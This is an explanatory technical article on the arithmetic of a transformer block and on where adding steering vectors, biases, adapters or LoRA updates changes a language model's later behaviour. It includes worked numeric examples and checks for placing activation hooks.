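# Where to intervene in a transformer block, and how an early-layer change reaches later behaviour

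## What a transformer block computes

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The text passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks, which have the same design but separate learned weights. Anyone who has the weights can intervene partway up the stack by adding a fixed list of numbers at one layer, inserting a small trained module, or editing the weights themselves. People do this, for example, to make a model refuse harmful requests more often or flatter its users less. A change near the bottom alters the input to every layer above it, and its eventual effect on the output can be large or close to zero. The arithmetic of a single block explains much of this variation.

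### A running vector for each token

The model first looks up each token in the embedding, a table that holds one vector for every entry in the model's vocabulary. That vector starts a running total. Each layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this total the residual stream, and most later work on the insides of language models assumes its description. Layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing itself, and any later layer can read what an earlier one writes there.

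OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, a stream of 2,880 numbers per token, and 36 blocks, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A prompt of a hundred tokens therefore has a hundred streams, and each block adds to every stream twice.

It adds twice because a block has two parts, or sublayers: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream of one token as it enters block $\ell$, and $N$ for a normalising step. The block then computes

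$$y_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(N(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$h_\ell = y_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(N(y_\ell)\big)$$

The first line omits the normalised streams of earlier tokens, which attention also takes as input. The vector $y_\ell$ is the mid-block stream, and $h_\ell$ is the post-block stream, which is also the input of the next block. The MLP takes $y_\ell$ as input, not $h_{\ell-1}$, so its input already includes attention's contribution. This order determines which insertion points for a change are interchangeable.

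### Normalisation

Most current models use RMS normalisation, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale:

$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the stream, $\gamma$ is the vector of learned scales, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that this step contributed little. In their tests, dropping it cut running time by 7% to 64% and gave comparable results. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that have switched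 to RMSNorm.

Doubling every number in $h$ leaves $N(h)$ unchanged, so a sublayer receives the direction of the stream but not its length. This matters for interventions because a vector of a given length, added at right angles to the stream, turns a short stream further than a long one.

The position of the normalising step also matters. In the equations above, the sublayer gets a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself continues unnormalised. This is called pre-norm. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalised the stream after every addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a post-norm model has large gradients near its output at the start of training, so the learning rate has to begin very low and climb. Without this warm-up, the paper's post-norm German-to-English translation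 model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without the warm-up. Pre-norm also matters for interventions because nothing rescales the stream between blocks, so a vector that someone adds to the stream stays there at full length.

### Attention

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. In each head, learned matrices turn each token's normalised stream into a query, a key and a value. The head scores every token up to and including the current one by taking the dot product of that token's key with the current token's query and dividing by a constant. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix maps the result back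 to the width of the stream. The sublayer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs.

Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head as moving information, because it reads from the stream of one token and writes to the stream of another. Nothing else in the block does this, so if a change alters only the third token's stream, it can affect the tenth token only through attention. Some layers also limit how far attention can carry the change. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the layers restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens.

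### The gated MLP

The MLP takes the normalised mid-block stream, $x = N(y_\ell)$, and computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big)$$

The up-projection $W_u$ maps $x$ to a wider vector. The gate-projection $W_g$ maps $x$ to a second vector of the same width, which then passes through a nonlinear function $\phi$. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry gives the MLP hidden activations, so the gate can pass, shrink or flip the sign of each entry of the first vector. The down-projection $W_d$ maps the hidden activations back to the width of the stream, and the block adds the resulting MLP output to the stream.

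The usual choice of $\phi$ is the SiLU, $\phi(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to zero for strongly negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$. The gated MLP with this $\phi$ is called SwiGLU, and it is the most widely used version in recent models according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced this form. Earlier MLPs had two matrices and no gate. Gating adds a third matrix, so Shazeer narrowed the hidden vector from 3,072 to 2,048 entries to keep the parameter count equal. The gated versions still predicted held-out text better, though Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement.

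Shazeer also left out the biases (constant terms) that older MLPs had, and many later models do the same. These models have no MLP bias to edit, so anyone who wants one has to add it.

Large models often replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts. In gpt-oss-120b, each block holds 128 gated MLPs. A small linear map, the router, scores them for each token, and only the top four run. The block adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream, as it would a single MLP's output. The router's scores also depend on the stream, so a change in an earlier layer can alter which experts run as well as what they compute.

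### From the last stream to a probability

After the last block the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores called logits. A softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. To generate text, the model's software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the computation again.

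### The final stream is a sum

Call the attention output of block $\ell$ $a_\ell$ and its MLP output $m_\ell$. The two update equations together give $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$. Apply this from the last block, $L$, back down to the embedding $e$, and

$$h_L = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right)$$

*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that each term in the residual sum has a coefficient of exactly one. In gpt-oss-120b, a token's final residual stream is its embedding plus 72 sublayer outputs.

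This sum is linear in the sublayer outputs, but not in anything a person might add to the stream, because each output is a nonlinear function of everything earlier sublayers have written. John Hewitt makes this point in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, which he wrote because he kept hearing people cite the stream's linearity as a reason to trust their methods.

A stream with two entries shows how normalization changes the effect of an added vector. Let $h = (1, 7)$. Its root mean square is 5, so with the learned scales set to one, the next sublayer receives $(0.2, 1.4)$. Adding $(6, 0)$ changes the stream to $(7, 7)$ and the sublayer's input to $(1, 1)$. The second entry of the input falls from 1.4 to 1, even though the added vector is zero there. Adding $(6, 0)$ again raises the first entry by only about 0.25, compared with 0.8 the first time. These effects come from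 normalization alone, before the MLP's nonlinearity or the attention softmax is applied.

Some recent models depart from the plain sum, so it is worth checking a new model's design before applying a method to it. Gemma-2 normalises each sublayer's output again before adding it, so the terms of the sum are the normalised outputs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) warns that the name `post_attention_layernorm` refers to this extra step in Gemma-2, but to the ordinary normalisation before the MLP in Llama and Qwen. Other designs change the sum itself. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed coefficients with learned ones that depend on the input. They argue that the plain sum lets the stream grow with depth, which dilutes each layer's contribution. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use a widened stream and mix its parts between layers. *Ablate and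 Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

### Changing the stream from outside

Any change that someone makes to the activations inside a model during a run is a perturbation. The layer where it enters is the source layer, and the later layer where someone measures its effect is the target layer. Suppose the perturbation is a vector $v$, added to one token's stream after block $q$. At the end of the stack that token's stream is

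$$h_L' = h_L + v + \sum_{\ell=q+1}^{L} \left(\Delta a_\ell + \Delta m_\ell\right)$$

where $\Delta a_\ell$ and $\Delta m_\ell$ are the amounts by which the later outputs have changed in response. The vector $v$ itself arrives intact. What accompanies it is the hard part, since the response can amplify $v$, cancel it or point somewhere else entirely. For the tokens that come after, $v$ has no term of its own, and the response is all there is. Even the first step of the response is hard to isolate: Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, observe that a perturbation of the stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once. For a very small $v$, a matrix called the Jacobian gives the total change at the target layer.

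Researchers disagree about how reassuring it is that $v$ stays intact. Elhage and colleagues call the stream "deeply linear" because each layer begins by reading it through a linear map and ends by writing to it through another. They set normalisation aside as just a variable scaling, but the two-entry example shows that this scaling is itself a source of nonlinearity. They were also studying toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Hewitt replies that starting with a linear map does not make a function any more linear. He adds that an ordinary network with no residual connections would pass the same test, with a coefficient of one on the latest layer and zero on all the others.

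Hewitt seems to be right about linearity, but his comparison omits one difference. In a network without residual connections, $v$ affects later layers only through the next layer's output, whereas in a transformer it stays in the stream until some later layer writes its negative. Later layers may do this. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which would suit them to erasing what others have written, though they offer this only as a hint. Hewitt also grants that adding vectors to the stream often works in practice, perhaps because residual connections make it easy for training to find functions that use the additive flow. He asks that each method be justified by its own results and not by the architecture.

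The simplest such method is the steering vector, a fixed vector that someone adds to the stream at a chosen point to change behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it as

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common recipe for $v$ is a difference of means. Suppose the aim is a more formal tone. Run the model on a hundred formal letters and a hundred chatty messages, record the stream at block 10 each time, average each group, and subtract the chatty average from the formal one. Adding a multiple of the result at block 10 while the model answers a new question should then make the answer more formal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate the recipe with code safety, using safe and malicious prompts for the two groups.

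A steering vector is the same for every input. An adapter is a small trained module that computes the vector to add from the activations at some point in the model, so it can change them a lot on one prompt and very little on another. In the notation above, it replaces $\alpha v$ with a learned function of $h$.

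## Deciding where in the block to add the change

An instruction to add a steering vector "at block 10" is incomplete, because a block has about ten places to add it. Some of these places give exactly the same model for the same vector, so choosing among them is a matter of convenience, but others give a different model, sometimes a very different one. You can tell these cases apart by following the vector forward to the first computation that takes it as input.

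### The points in order

The table follows the computation through one block.

| Point | First computation to receive the change |
|---|---|
| Block input | Attention, through the normalised copy of the stream |
| Queries | The scores that the edited token gives to itself and earlier tokens |
| Keys | The scores that the edited token gets from itself and later tokens |
| Values | The weighted averages at the edited token and at later tokens |
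| Head outputs | The output matrix $W_o$, then the same block's MLP |
| Attention output | The same block's MLP |
| Mid-block stream | The same block's MLP |
| MLP hidden activations | The down-projection $W_d$, then the next block's attention |
| MLP output | The next block's attention |
| Post-block stream | The next block's attention |

In the last block, the final normalisation and the unembedding take the place of the next block's attention.

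At the block input, the exact position of the edit matters because the stream splits there. One copy goes through the normalising step into attention, and the other continues up the stack. A vector added before the split reaches both copies, while one added to the normalised copy affects the stream only through attention's output. *DISCO* (2025) calls this second kind of edit communication steering, since attention is where tokens exchange information. *DISCO*'s own method adds difference-of-means vectors to the queries and values. The queries and values often separated examples of a concept better than the head outputs did.

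### Four points that give the same model

Take a plain pre-norm block and give its down-projection a constant bias $v$. The MLP output becomes $m_\ell + v$, and the post-block stream becomes

$$h_\ell' = y_\ell + (m_\ell + v) = (y_\ell + m_\ell) + v = h_\ell + v$$

The middle expressions differ only in how they group the sum. In the left one, $v$ is part of the MLP output. In the right one, it is added to the post-block stream, which is also the input of block $\ell+1$. No computation uses the MLP output before the block adds it to the stream. So adding $v$ as a bias on the down-projection, or to the MLP output, the post-block stream or the next block's input, produces the same later activations and logits, apart from rounding.

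The argument is exact, so it holds for any prompt and for a vector of any length. It also holds for an adapter that computes its vector from the same activations in each case. In a mixture-of-experts block, adding a bias $v$ to every expert adds $v$ times the sum of the active experts' router weights, so the equivalence holds only if those weights sum to one.

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post about finding steering vectors without labelled examples, relies on this equivalence when it treats a steering vector for the stream and a bias on one layer's MLP output as the same edit. The equivalence also simplifies deployment, because someone who has found a good vector by editing activations can store it in the weights as a bias and run the model with no special code beyond support for that bias.

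### Before the MLP

Now add the same $v$ one step earlier, to the mid-block stream. The MLP takes that stream as input, so its output changes too:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + v + \Big[\mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(N(y_\ell + v)\big) - \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(N(y_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket is the response of the block's own MLP and is generally not zero. Adding $v$ to the attention output gives the same result as adding it to the mid-block stream $y_\ell$, because $y_\ell$ is the block input plus the attention output.

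A small example shows the size of the difference. Let the mid-block stream be $(1, 7)$ from earlier, which normalises to $(0.2, 1.4)$, and give the MLP a single hidden activation $u$. The gate projection picks out the first entry of the normalised stream, and the up projection picks out the second. For simplicity, let $\phi$ be the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The down projection turns $u$ into $(0, 5u)$. Without any edit, $u = 0.2 \times 1.4 = 0.28$, the MLP output is $(0, 1.4)$, and the post-block stream is $(1, 8.4)$.

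Adding $v = (6, 0)$ to either the MLP output or the post-block stream gives a post-block stream of $(7, 8.4)$. But adding $v$ to the mid-block stream changes that stream to $(7, 7)$, which normalises to $(1, 1)$. Then $u = 1$, the MLP output is $(0, 5)$, and the post-block stream is $(7, 12)$. Its second entry is 3.6 higher than in the first two cases, although the second entry of $v$ is zero.

Moving $v$ earlier, to the block input, also changes attention's output at the edited token and at every later token that attends to it. A vector that works at one point may therefore fail at another, so it is normally best to add a difference of means at the point where the activations were recorded. This does not make an earlier point better or worse in itself.

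### Inside the MLP

A bias $b$ on the hidden activations goes through the down-projection before it reaches the stream. If someone adds it after the gate has done its multiplication, the result is

$$W_d(u + b) = W_d u + W_d b$$

This is the same as adding the fixed vector $W_d b$ to the MLP output. In the small example, $b = 1$ adds $(0, 5)$ for every prompt. No choice of $b$ could add $(6, 0)$, because that down-projection writes only to the second entry. Real MLPs usually have more hidden activations than the stream has entries, so there are typically many biases $b$ that produce the same $W_d b$.

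Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, used the simplest edit of this kind. To control how far a model leans towards buying or selling shares, they added a constant $\Delta$ to one hidden activation, at every token, just before the down-projection. For each of 427 stock tickers, they gave the model equal amounts of favourable and unfavourable evidence and asked for a decision. They then scored the model as buys minus sells, divided by the total. In all five models they tested, the score moved steadily in one direction as $\Delta$ grew. Changing hidden activation 4,099 in layer 23 of Qwen3-8B moved the score across the full scale, though the range was narrower in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They found no systematic loss of performance across seven general and financial benchmarks.

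In a plain pre-norm block, raising hidden activation $n$ by $\Delta$ adds $\Delta$ times column $n$ of $W_d$ to the residual stream. That column generally has nonzero entries throughout, so the edit is an ordinary steering vector whose direction is a column of $W_d$. This mostly removes the contrast Park and colleagues draw between the edit and steering vectors, which usually change many entries at once. The finding is still useful because it suggests looking for steering directions among the columns of $W_d$, which are a finite list, but it is weaker evidence that the behaviour belongs to a single neuron.

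A bias added before the nonlinearity no longer has a fixed effect. In the small example, adding 1 to the output of the gate-projection raises the second entry of the MLP output by 7 when the mid-block stream is $(1, 7)$ and by 5 when it is $(7, 7)$. The entry does not rise when the stream is $(-7, 1)$, because the gate's input is still negative after the addition. The effect of a bias on the output of the up-projection also depends on the prompt, because the gate multiplies it.

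### Inside attention

Suppose someone adds the same vector $b$ to the value of every token. In each head, with attention weights $w_{ij}$ from token $i$ to token $j$,

$$\sum_j w_{ij}(v_j + b) = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j + b \sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j + b$$

Adding the same vector $b$ to every token's value adds $b$ to the head's output, however the head distributes its attention, because the attention weights sum to one. The output matrix then maps $b$ to a fixed vector, so the edit is equivalent to a bias on the attention output. If $b$ is added to the values of only some tokens, each head's output changes by $b$ multiplied by the total weight on those tokens.

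This result does not hold for some recent models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned number to the denominator of each head's softmax. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than one, so the head passes on only a fraction of $b$, and the fraction varies from token to token.

A constant added to every key has no effect at all in the original form of attention. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

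$$\frac{q_i \cdot (k_j + b)}{\sqrt{d'}} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}} + \frac{q_i \cdot b}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

where $d'$ is the width of a head. The last term is the same for every $j$, and a softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved that the key bias is redundant for this reason, and confirmed it in experiments on language modelling, understanding and generation. They also argue that the value bias has a more prominent role than the query bias.

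Most current models use rotary position encoding, which changes the answer. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. Write $R_j$ for the rotation at position $j$. A bias added to the keys before the rotation contributes

$$(R_i q_i)^\top R_j b = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, b$$

to each score, before the division by $\sqrt{d'}$. This depends on $j$, so it generally does not cancel. With two entries, a quarter turn per position and $q_i = b = (1, 0)$, the bias adds 1 to the current token's score, nothing to the previous token's, and $-1$ to that of the token before it. A bias added after the rotation contributes $(R_i q_i)^\top b$, which is the same for every $j$ and cancels as before. Two places a few lines apart in the model's code therefore behave completely differently. In models with a learned number in the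 softmax denominator, even a constant shift has an effect, because it applies to the tokens' scores and leaves that number alone.

Queries are the most popular of these three points for steering. Adding $\lambda r$ to a query changes its score with token $j$ by

$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

Luo and colleagues argue that query edits are easier to analyse than stream edits, which have many effects at once. A query edit changes the attention scores only by adding one explicit term, and the attention weights change only if that term differs between keys.

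Luo and colleagues used the formula to work out why query steering harms unrelated abilities. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and steering tended to move attention away from them. Removing from $r$ the directions in which keys vary most eliminated most of the steering, even when those directions covered only 20% of the variation. They instead removed only the components that shift attention from heavily attended tokens to the rest, in the heads most prone to this shift. They report that this cut the loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

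This is a good argument for query edits when the concern is attention inside the edited layer. It doesn't extend to later layers, because the altered attention output is added to the residual stream, and later layers respond to it as they would to any other perturbation. The edit also changes each attention score by a single term only if the keys are left alone. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) puts adapters on the query, key, value and output projections, so each score changes by three terms, including a product of the query change and the key change.

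### A comparison of the attention side and the MLP side

Few papers test two points in the same block against each other. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, did so with a method for making a model's answers more varied. It generates several answers in parallel and, at each token, adds vectors that push their activations apart. They asked Gemma-1.1-2B to write 20 tests for each of a set of programs, and compared adding the vectors to the head outputs, just before $W_o$, with adding them on the MLP side. A constant $C$ set the strength. These are the results at a sampling temperature of 0.6, in percent:

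| Edit | Valid syntax | Runs without error | Program lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.45 | 1.29 | 3.01 |
| Head outputs, $C = 0.1$ | 89.19 | 1.71 | 12.10 |
| Head outputs, $C = 0.5$ | 79.24 | 3.86 | 34.07 |
| MLP side, $C = 0.1$ | 90.74 | 6.52 | 33.23 |
| MLP side, $C = 0.5$ | 24.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The pattern was similar at the other temperatures. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the attention side tolerates stronger edits, perhaps because later layers have more opportunity to compensate. They made the attention side their default.

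The results seem to support a narrower claim. The weaker MLP-side edit covers almost as many lines as the stronger attention-side edit, and more of its tests run. The collapse at $C = 0.5$ may only mean that the edit was too strong. The method sets the length of each added vector from the activations at the chosen point. At the first generated token, the 20 runs have identical activations, and the formula makes each vector about 3.2 times as long as the activation it modifies. Adding such a vector to a head output changes the stream less than adding one to the stream itself, because the stream is much longer than the head output.

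The paper is also unclear about where the edit in the MLP-side rows was applied. Its text describes an edit to the MLP output, but its table calls it an edit to the residual stream. The difference matters because the vector depends on the activations at the chosen point, whereas a fixed vector would have the same effect at either. The table also lists the same figures for the weaker MLP-side edit at temperatures 0.8 and 1.0, which looks like a copying error. A fair comparison would match the size of the change that reaches the residual stream and test more than two strengths.

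### Where the main equivalence fails

In Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, adding a bias to the down-projection is not equivalent to adding the same vector to the post-block stream, because the bias goes through an extra normalisation first. In the small example, the MLP output $(0, 1.4)$ normalises to about $(0, 1.41)$. With the bias $(6, 0)$ it becomes $(6, 1.4)$, which normalises to about $(1.38, 0.32)$. The first entry gains 1.38 instead of 6, and no bias could raise it above 1.41. Adding a vector after the extra normalisation is still equivalent to adding it to the post-block stream. Both models also normalise the attention output before it joins the mid-block stream.

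The equivalence also assumes that the edits cover the same tokens. A bias in the weights acts on every token, including those in the prompt, but many steering scripts edit only the last token or only the generated ones. Caching can also change which tokens an edit affects, because software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them to save time. If someone switches an edit on after the model has processed the prompt, the prompt's stored keys and values still come from the unedited model.

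Operations other than addition give different results at the two locations because, in the post-block stream, they also act on $y_\ell$. Doubling the MLP output gives $y_\ell + 2m_\ell$, but doubling the post-block stream gives $2y_\ell + 2m_\ell$. The same is true of projection, which removes the component along some direction. In the small example, removing the second entry of the MLP output leaves a post-block stream of $(1, 7)$. Removing it from the post-block stream leaves $(1, 0)$, which also deletes what earlier layers wrote to that entry.

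### Parallel blocks and models with several streams

Some models, including GPT-J and the Pythia family, run attention and the MLP side by side on the same block input:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(N(h_{\ell-1})\big) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(N(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

There is no mid-block residual stream, and the MLP never receives the attention output. Adding a constant to the attention output therefore has the same effect as adding it at the other equivalent points. Adding a bias to all the values has the same effect as adding the bias, mapped by $W_o$, at any of these points.

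Hyper-connections complicate matters more. They replace the single stream with several parallel ones, four in the case of the model that *Motif 3* (2026) describes. Stack one token's $n$ streams as the rows of a matrix $X$. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) sets out the arrangement, in which a sublayer $f$ takes a weighted sum of the streams as input and writes its output back with another set of weights:

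$$x = p^\top X, \qquad X' = MX + c\, f(x)^\top$$

Here $p$ holds the reading weights, $c$ holds the writing weights, and $M$ mixes the streams. Attention and the MLP still have inputs and outputs of the ordinary width, as *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) notes, so the intervention points inside them are unchanged.

With writing weights, two parts of the main equivalence still hold: a bias on the down-projection matches an addition to the MLP output, and the post-block streams are the next block's input. But a bias $v$ now adds $c_i v$ to stream $i$, rather than $v$. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, a bias of $(6, 0)$ adds $(3, 0)$ to one stream and $(9, 0)$ to the other. In Motif 3 the weights depend on the token, so a constant bias does not match any constant edit to the streams.

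Anyone who edits the streams directly has to choose which ones to change. *mHC* (2025) requires the entries of $M$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one. Because the rows sum to one, mixing preserves a vector added equally to all the streams, so adding it this way is the closest counterpart to editing an ordinary residual stream. A vector added to one stream spreads to the others, but its total across the streams stays the same. The original hyper-connections had no such constraint, and *xHC* (2026) warns that repeated mixing could then amplify or weaken a signal with depth.

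Even the equal edit changes the reading, writing and mixing weights, because these models compute those weights from the streams. There is little evidence yet on which stream to choose. *Ablate and Rescue* adapts activation patching, which swaps activations between runs, for models with several streams. But *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) says research on how trained models use their streams is only just beginning.

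### Mistakes in placing a hook

Most people make these edits with a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen module runs and that can replace the module's input or output. If a hook edits the wrong place, the model still produces fluent text, with no sign of the mistake.

The most common mistake is to make the edit one layer too early or too late. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the list of recorded streams begins with the embedding, so entry 10 is the output of the tenth block, which the code calls `layers[9]`. You can check for this mistake by running the same prompt with and without the edit and subtracting the recorded streams. The difference should be zero at every point before the intended one and equal to $v$ there. It will be zero everywhere if the software ignores the hook's return value, and $2v$ at the intended point if the hook was registered twice.

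A hook on the output of a normalising step changes the copy that goes into the sublayer but does not directly change the residual stream. You can check where a vector $v$ was added by comparing runs with and without it, then subtracting the differences in the attention output and the MLP output from the difference in the post-block stream. The result is $v$ if the vector was added directly to the stream, and zero if it was added only to the normalised copy.

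Adding $v$ to the MLP output and $-v$ to the next block's input tests for an overlooked normalisation after the sublayer. In a plain pre-norm block, the two additions cancel and the logits match those of the unedited model. If the logits differ, some operation lies between the two points. Moving the $+v$ to the attention output should break the cancellation. If it doesn't, the block probably runs attention and the MLP in parallel.

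Adding a fixed vector $b$ to the hidden activations on two unrelated prompts shows whether the hook comes before or after the nonlinearity. The edit changes the MLP output by $W_d b$ on both prompts if the hook comes after the gate's multiplication, and differently on each prompt if it comes before. For keys, the test is to add one large vector to all of them and check the attention weights in that layer. If the weights change in a rotary model with an ordinary softmax, the hook comes before the rotation.

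To find errors in token position, one can generate an answer with the edit on, then feed the prompt and answer back in a single pass without the cache and compare the logits at each token. A hook that edits "the last token" fails this test because it edits every new token during generation but only the final one in the single pass.

All these checks need 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many models use, the numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.2 to a stream entry of 100 leaves it at exactly 100.

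## Choosing between a fixed bias, an adapter and a weight update

The edit at the chosen insertion point can be a fixed bias, which adds the same vector for every input, or an adapter or weight update, which adds a vector that depends on the activations. This dependence makes the edit more flexible, but it requires more parameters and makes the edit harder to inspect. Several recent experiments suggest that training often leaves much of the added flexibility unused.

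### What each form can add

The table shows what each form adds to one token's stream, where $u$ is the vector of MLP hidden activations and $h$ is the stream after the block. The last column gives the number of trained parameters in one block of a model whose stream has 2,000 entries and whose hidden vector has 8,000.

| Form | Vector added | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | $v$ | 2,000 |
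| Rank-1 LoRA on the down-projection | $b\,(a \cdot u)$ | 10,000 |
| Rank-$r$ LoRA on the down-projection | $\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot u)$ | $10{,}000\,r$ |
| Bottleneck adapter on the stream | $W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$ | $4{,}000\,r$ |
| Any change to the down-projection | $(\Delta W_d)\,u$ | 16 million |

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) writes the corrected matrix as

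$$W = W_0 + \eta BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns and $\eta$ sets the scale. By default $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so training begins from the original model. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$. The dot product of $a$ with the matrix's input gives the amount, and $b$ gives the direction. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore describes a LoRA as a set of steering vectors whose strengths depend on the input.

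The small example from the previous section shows how a LoRA differs from a bias. Its single hidden activation $u$ is 0.28 when the mid-block stream is $(1, 7)$, 1 when it is $(7, 7)$ and 0 when it is $(-7, 1)$. A bias of $(6, 0)$ adds the same vector in all three cases. A rank-1 LoRA with $a = 1$ and $b = (6, 0)$ adds $(1.68, 0)$ in the first case, $(6, 0)$ in the second and nothing in the third.

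This LoRA cannot reproduce the bias, because $a \cdot u$ is zero at $(-7, 1)$ for every $a$. A real MLP has thousands of hidden activations, and training may well find an $a$ for which $a \cdot u$ hardly varies. So a LoRA can approximate a fixed bias closely even if it cannot reproduce it exactly. A linear bottleneck adapter has the same limitation unless it includes a constant term.

All this holds for the down-projection, whose output is added directly to the residual stream in a plain pre-norm block. A LoRA on the gate-projection acts before the nonlinearity, so its effect on the stream isn't confined to $r$ directions. Jafari and colleagues note that in attention, the direct change to each projection's output stays within $r$ directions and the context determines how large it is along each one, but the softmax makes the combined effect nonlinear.

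Let $\delta$ be the ideal change to the activations on a given example. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the fixed vector with the smallest average squared error is the mean of $\delta$, and the error that remains is the variance of $\delta$. If the ideal change is $(6, 0)$ on one prompt and $(2, 0)$ on another, the best fixed vector is $(4, 0)$, which is off by 2 each time. If the ideal changes are $(6, 0)$ and $(-6, 0)$, the best fixed vector is zero. An adapter improves on the fixed vector only to the extent that its input activations predict which change the prompt needs.

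Im and Li also compared the mean difference with three other ways of computing a vector, on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The mean difference gave the highest multiple-choice accuracy on all seven. Part of the margin may come from vector length, because the vectors from principal component analysis had length one, the mean differences kept their natural length, and both were tested with the same range of multipliers. The theorem is also about matching activations, and the vector that matches them best may not change behaviour most.

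### Where the established methods fit

The bottleneck adapter came first, as a way to adapt one model to many tasks without retraining all its weights. Neil Houlsby and colleagues introduced it for text transformers in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019). It maps a sublayer's output down to a smaller vector, applies a nonlinearity, maps the result back up and adds it to the original output. One adapter follows attention and another follows the MLP, both before the sublayer's output is added to the residual stream. They also trained new normalisation parameters for each task. According to the survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), a later design kept only the adapter after the MLP and performed about as well with half as many adapters.

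*BitFit* (2021) froze the weight matrices of BERT, a model for classifying text, and trained only the existing bias terms and a final classifier. The biases made up less than 0.1% of the parameters, yet accuracy was comparable to what training the whole model achieved. Training only the query biases and the biases of the MLP's second layer also gave close to the same accuracy.

Only some of the biases that BitFit trains are fixed additions to the stream. *Unfreeze with Care* (2022) lists biases in the query, key and value projections, the normalisation steps and the MLP. The bias of the MLP's down-projection is a fixed addition. The query biases and the bias before the MLP's nonlinearity are not, so even this very small method changes the model differently on different prompts. BitFit therefore doesn't prove that fixed vectors are enough, although it is sometimes taken as proof.

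Edward Hu and colleagues published LoRA the same year. It can be applied to any weight matrix in the block, and adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training lets the model run at its original speed. In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues returned to modifying activations with ReFT, which trains a low-rank linear function of the residual stream and applies it at selected layers.

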